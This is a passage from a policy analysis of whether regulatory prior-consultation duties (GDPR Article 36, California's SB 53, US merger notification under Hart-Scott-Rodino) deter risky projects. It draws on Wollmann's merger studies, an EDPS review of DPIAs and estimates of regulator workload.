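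The hospital would consult if its managers expected the GDPR's maximum fine of €10 million. Even a 1 per cent chance of that fine is worth €100,000, which brings the left side to €110,000. With the smaller fine, the hospital would consult only if the chance of being caught exceeded 59 per cent. That threshold would fall to 16.5 per cent if the regulator answered in 13 days, the median for an informal American species consultation.

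The developer is already certain to be caught, because everyone can see a launch. The gain and the unwelcome answer cancel out, leaving a $1 million penalty against 30 days of delay. The developer therefore waits only if each day of delay costs it less than about $33,000. SB 53's main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, or about $1.4 million a day, so even for the smallest of them, each day of delay would have to cost less than 2.5 per cent of daily revenue.

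A penalty linked to turnover would work better. For a hypothetical developer with a turnover of $10 billion, the EU's maximum fine of 3 per cent would be $300 million, which would outweigh the cost of delay if the developer saw more than a 20 per cent chance of paying it. The threat of losing the product can be stronger still. A 10 per cent chance of export controls that cost the company $1 billion adds $100 million to the expected cost of not consulting, even without a fine.

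The inequality leaves out people who obey the law without calculating and organisations that never assessed their projects. The cost of consulting may also affect the assessment itself. A hospital that would lose €58,000 by consulting has a reason to give itself a score of 6 instead of 8, even if its managers aren't conscious of the temptation.

### When Congress raised a threshold

The twelve duties in the first table differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot isolate the effect of one feature. For example, the high count of American species consultations has several possible causes. The duties also cover different subjects, and a dam is much harder to conceal than a risk score. A better test would change one feature and keep the organisations, the regulator and the subject the same.

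The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the government before a large merger and then wait, usually for 10 to 30 days. Before the Act, companies sometimes merged quietly and hoped the government would notice only when their businesses were too entangled to separate. Congress raised the notification threshold from $15 million to $50 million, effective February 2001. Companies no longer had to report mergers between those values, though such mergers were still illegal if they harmed competition.

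In *Stealth Consolidation* (2019), the economist Thomas Wollmann compared these newly exempt mergers with larger ones that needed notification throughout, because an economic boom would increase both. He also compared mergers within an industry with other mergers, because a general shift towards small deals would affect both. Together, the comparisons isolate the change specific to small mergers between likely competitors, the mergers the government had most reason to examine.

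The yearly averages come from Wollmann's *Online Appendix to "Stealth Consolidation"* (2018).

| Yearly average | 1994–2000 | 2002–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| All notifications | 2,972 | 955 |
| Notifications of newly exempt mergers | 1,732 | 5 |
| Investigations of newly exempt mergers | 160 | 12 |
| Investigations of larger mergers | 286 | 250 |
| Mergers blocked, all sizes | 13 | 9 |

The government could still investigate a small merger if it heard of one, but it rarely did. Companies completed about 324 more small mergers a year within their own industries than the comparisons predict. To check whether very large mergers had distorted the result, Wollmann left out all mergers above $150 million. The estimated increase hardly changed, remaining at about a fifth.

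The increase is too large to come only from the government stopping fewer mergers. Before 2001 the government investigated only 160 mergers a year of the kind that became exempt. Even if it had stopped all of those, letting them through would explain less than half of the 324 additional mergers. Most of the additional mergers must be ones that companies would not have attempted if they had expected a review. Wollmann attributes effectively all of the rise to this change in companies' behaviour.

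Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, accepts that the higher threshold led to more mergers but objects to the suggestion that they did harm. Two companies with the same industry code may not compete, because the codes are usually far broader than a real market. Some of the new mergers may have been useful deals that paperwork had previously discouraged. Wollmann himself wrote that his results did not show which threshold was best, since exemptions also free officials for other cases. These are fair objections to the claim that the additional mergers were harmful, but they do not weaken the evidence that notification changed companies' behaviour.

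*The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty* associates the same reform with a shift towards repeat buyers and deals between firms in the same industry, although the pattern differs sharply between manufacturing and services. ProMarket's *Antitrust Deregulation Is Undermining Innovation* (2023) reports similar signs in many other countries that relaxed their notification rules.

Companies also adjusted deals to fall below the threshold. Wollmann had thought this unlikely because the law forbids it, and his data made it hard to test because 293 deals were worth exactly $50 million. Kepler, Naiker and Stewart later found an unusual number of deals just below the threshold (*Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021). The cluster moved each year when the government updated the threshold. It did not appear in the hotel and property industries, which are exempt whatever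 the price, so a general preference for certain prices can't explain it.

Buyers in these deals tended to pay less up front and more later if the business did well, which gave them more freedom in stating the deal's value. After such deals in retail, rivals' prices for the products they had in common rose markedly compared with prices for other products.

A company may also be able to avoid notification by changing the form of a deal. In March 2026 two senators asked whether Nvidia had done this by licensing technology from the AI chip maker Groq and hiring its key staff instead of buying the company, according to HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026).

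Exemption also seems to have made companies more secretive. In Wollmann's *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, deals with an undisclosed price grew by nearly 50 per cent relative to other deals by the end of the period. Publicity can draw attention to a merger that nobody had to report, whereas a company that has already notified the government gains nothing by hiding the price from it.

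Wollmann's study shows that the prospect of review can prevent risky plans, which is what defenders of Article 36 believe happens when few organisations consult. But the merger authorities had this effect while reading almost 3,000 notifications a year. They blocked few mergers, but companies knew that they would see the rest. The study doesn't estimate how many organisations ignore a duty, because it covers companies that were no longer required to notify, whereas a hospital that should consult under Article 36 and doesn't is breaking the law.

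### Telling prevention from silence

When few organisations consult, a regulator needs other evidence to tell whether they have reduced their risks or kept quiet about them.

An audit of assessments that organisations decided not to send to the regulator could help show whether they had really reduced the risks or had overrated their safeguards. An independent assessor would score the same projects without seeing the original results. The assessor should usually agree with the organisations if they had reduced the risks, but would find missing risks and a fair number of projects that should have gone to the regulator if they had overrated their safeguards.

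The closest evidence comes from the EDPS's review of 79 such DPIAs, which supports silence as the explanation. Besides the 37 that fell short on risks to people's rights, 15 lacked the minimum content the law requires, usually because they didn't assess whether the processing was proportionate. Only 45 documented any input from the data protection officer, and García Sánchez reports that some institutions overruled the officer. He also warns institutions against copying their suppliers' documentation when they choose safeguards. In *Sectorbeeld Overheid* (2024), the Dutch regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, complains of missing or poor DPIAs in government.

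The EDPS judged the documents and did not rescore the projects, so a poor assessment doesn't prove that the project was dangerous. A sample of 79 is also small for finding rare cases. If 2 per cent of projects had a high remaining risk, a random sample of that size would contain none of them about one time in five. With 300 projects, the chance would be below 1 per cent. The auditor should draw the sample from purchasing records or an inventory, so that it includes projects without a DPIA.

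The next check is whether the promised safeguards exist a year later and work. At the hospital, an inspector could check how often radiologists disagree with the machine's ranking, and whether they record their own view before seeing the ranking. Prevention becomes the more plausible explanation if nearly all the safeguards are in place, but if many lapsed after approval, the hospital's low score was a wrong forecast. Hardly any systematic evidence of this kind exists for data protection or for the American projects that avoided a full environmental study by promising safeguards.

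The most persuasive evidence that organisations keep back unsafe projects would be that unreported projects do more harm than similar ones a regulator has reviewed. Wollmann made almost this comparison for American kidney dialysis clinics, described in *How to Get Away with Merger* (Microeconomic Insights). About 4,000 clinics changed hands between 1996 and 2017, and buyers had to report only around half of these purchases. Medicare, the public insurance programme, largely sets the price of dialysis, so clinics compete for patients mainly on quality.

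When a reported purchase would have left patients with very little choice, the buyer had to sell the clinic in nearly 90 per cent of cases. Buyers almost never had to sell after unreported purchases, even when one company gained a local monopoly. Health outcomes had been stable before the unreported purchases that greatly reduced competition. Afterwards, patients' survival rate fell from 86 to 84 per cent, and the share admitted to hospital rose from 64 to 68 per cent.

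Those buyers were legally exempt, so they had not misjudged or hidden a risk. The result shows that a regulator can miss serious harm when its trigger is easy to check but badly matched to the danger. For example, a clinic worth a few million dollars is tiny by the standards of merger law but may account for half of its town's market.

Data protection regulators could collect similar evidence. Whenever they investigated a breach or complaint, they could check whether the organisation had done a DPIA and foreseen the harm, and how it had scored the remaining risk. After a few years they would know how often serious harm came from projects that organisations had rated safe. The ICO would have to investigate far more than 3 per cent of reported breaches to learn much this way.

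The EU institutions provide some evidence for both explanations. They abandoned four projects in three years after a DPIA, which is the most direct form of prevention. But the quality of the 79 DPIAs makes it hard to believe that all the accepted risks were low.

### What high uptake costs

Suppose the regulator in the hypothetical funnel received 250 consultations a year instead of five, and each took 20 working days to review. The work would grow from 100 days a year to 5,000, which would require about 23 full-time staff. If only 2 per cent of the projects had a high remaining risk, five would need the regulator's attention, and the other 245 would have waited up to fourteen weeks for little benefit.

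Regulators have had this problem in practice. The EDPS fell behind when it had to check institutions' staff appraisals, and the EPA now finishes few chemical reviews on time. The EDPS had hardly any formal consultations to handle, yet when the European Commission asked institutions whether its advice came in time, 33 per cent were neutral or thought it mostly came too late.

Before 2001 the merger authorities managed their caseload by investigating about one notification in seven and letting the rest proceed after a short wait. Wollmann estimates that requiring companies to report every acquisition in the dialysis industry from 1996 to 2017 would have cost the government about $10 million and brought benefits of $2.1 billion, mostly in longer lives. The cost is low partly because the requirement would have deterred companies from proposing many of the harmful acquisitions. The estimate leaves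 out the companies' own costs, and it comes from a model of one industry in which a bad merger can kill people, so the ratio of benefits to costs would probably be much lower elsewhere.

Sorting would help in the invented example too. If officials spent one day on each of the 250 files and another 20 days on each of the most doubtful tenth, they would need 750 days instead of 5,000. Most of the organisations could have an answer within a couple of weeks, which would make them more willing to come forward. However, the officials would have to use that one day to look for mistakes, because clearances as quick as the Fish and Wildlife Service's stickers in South Florida would give organisations little reason to take more care with their next project.
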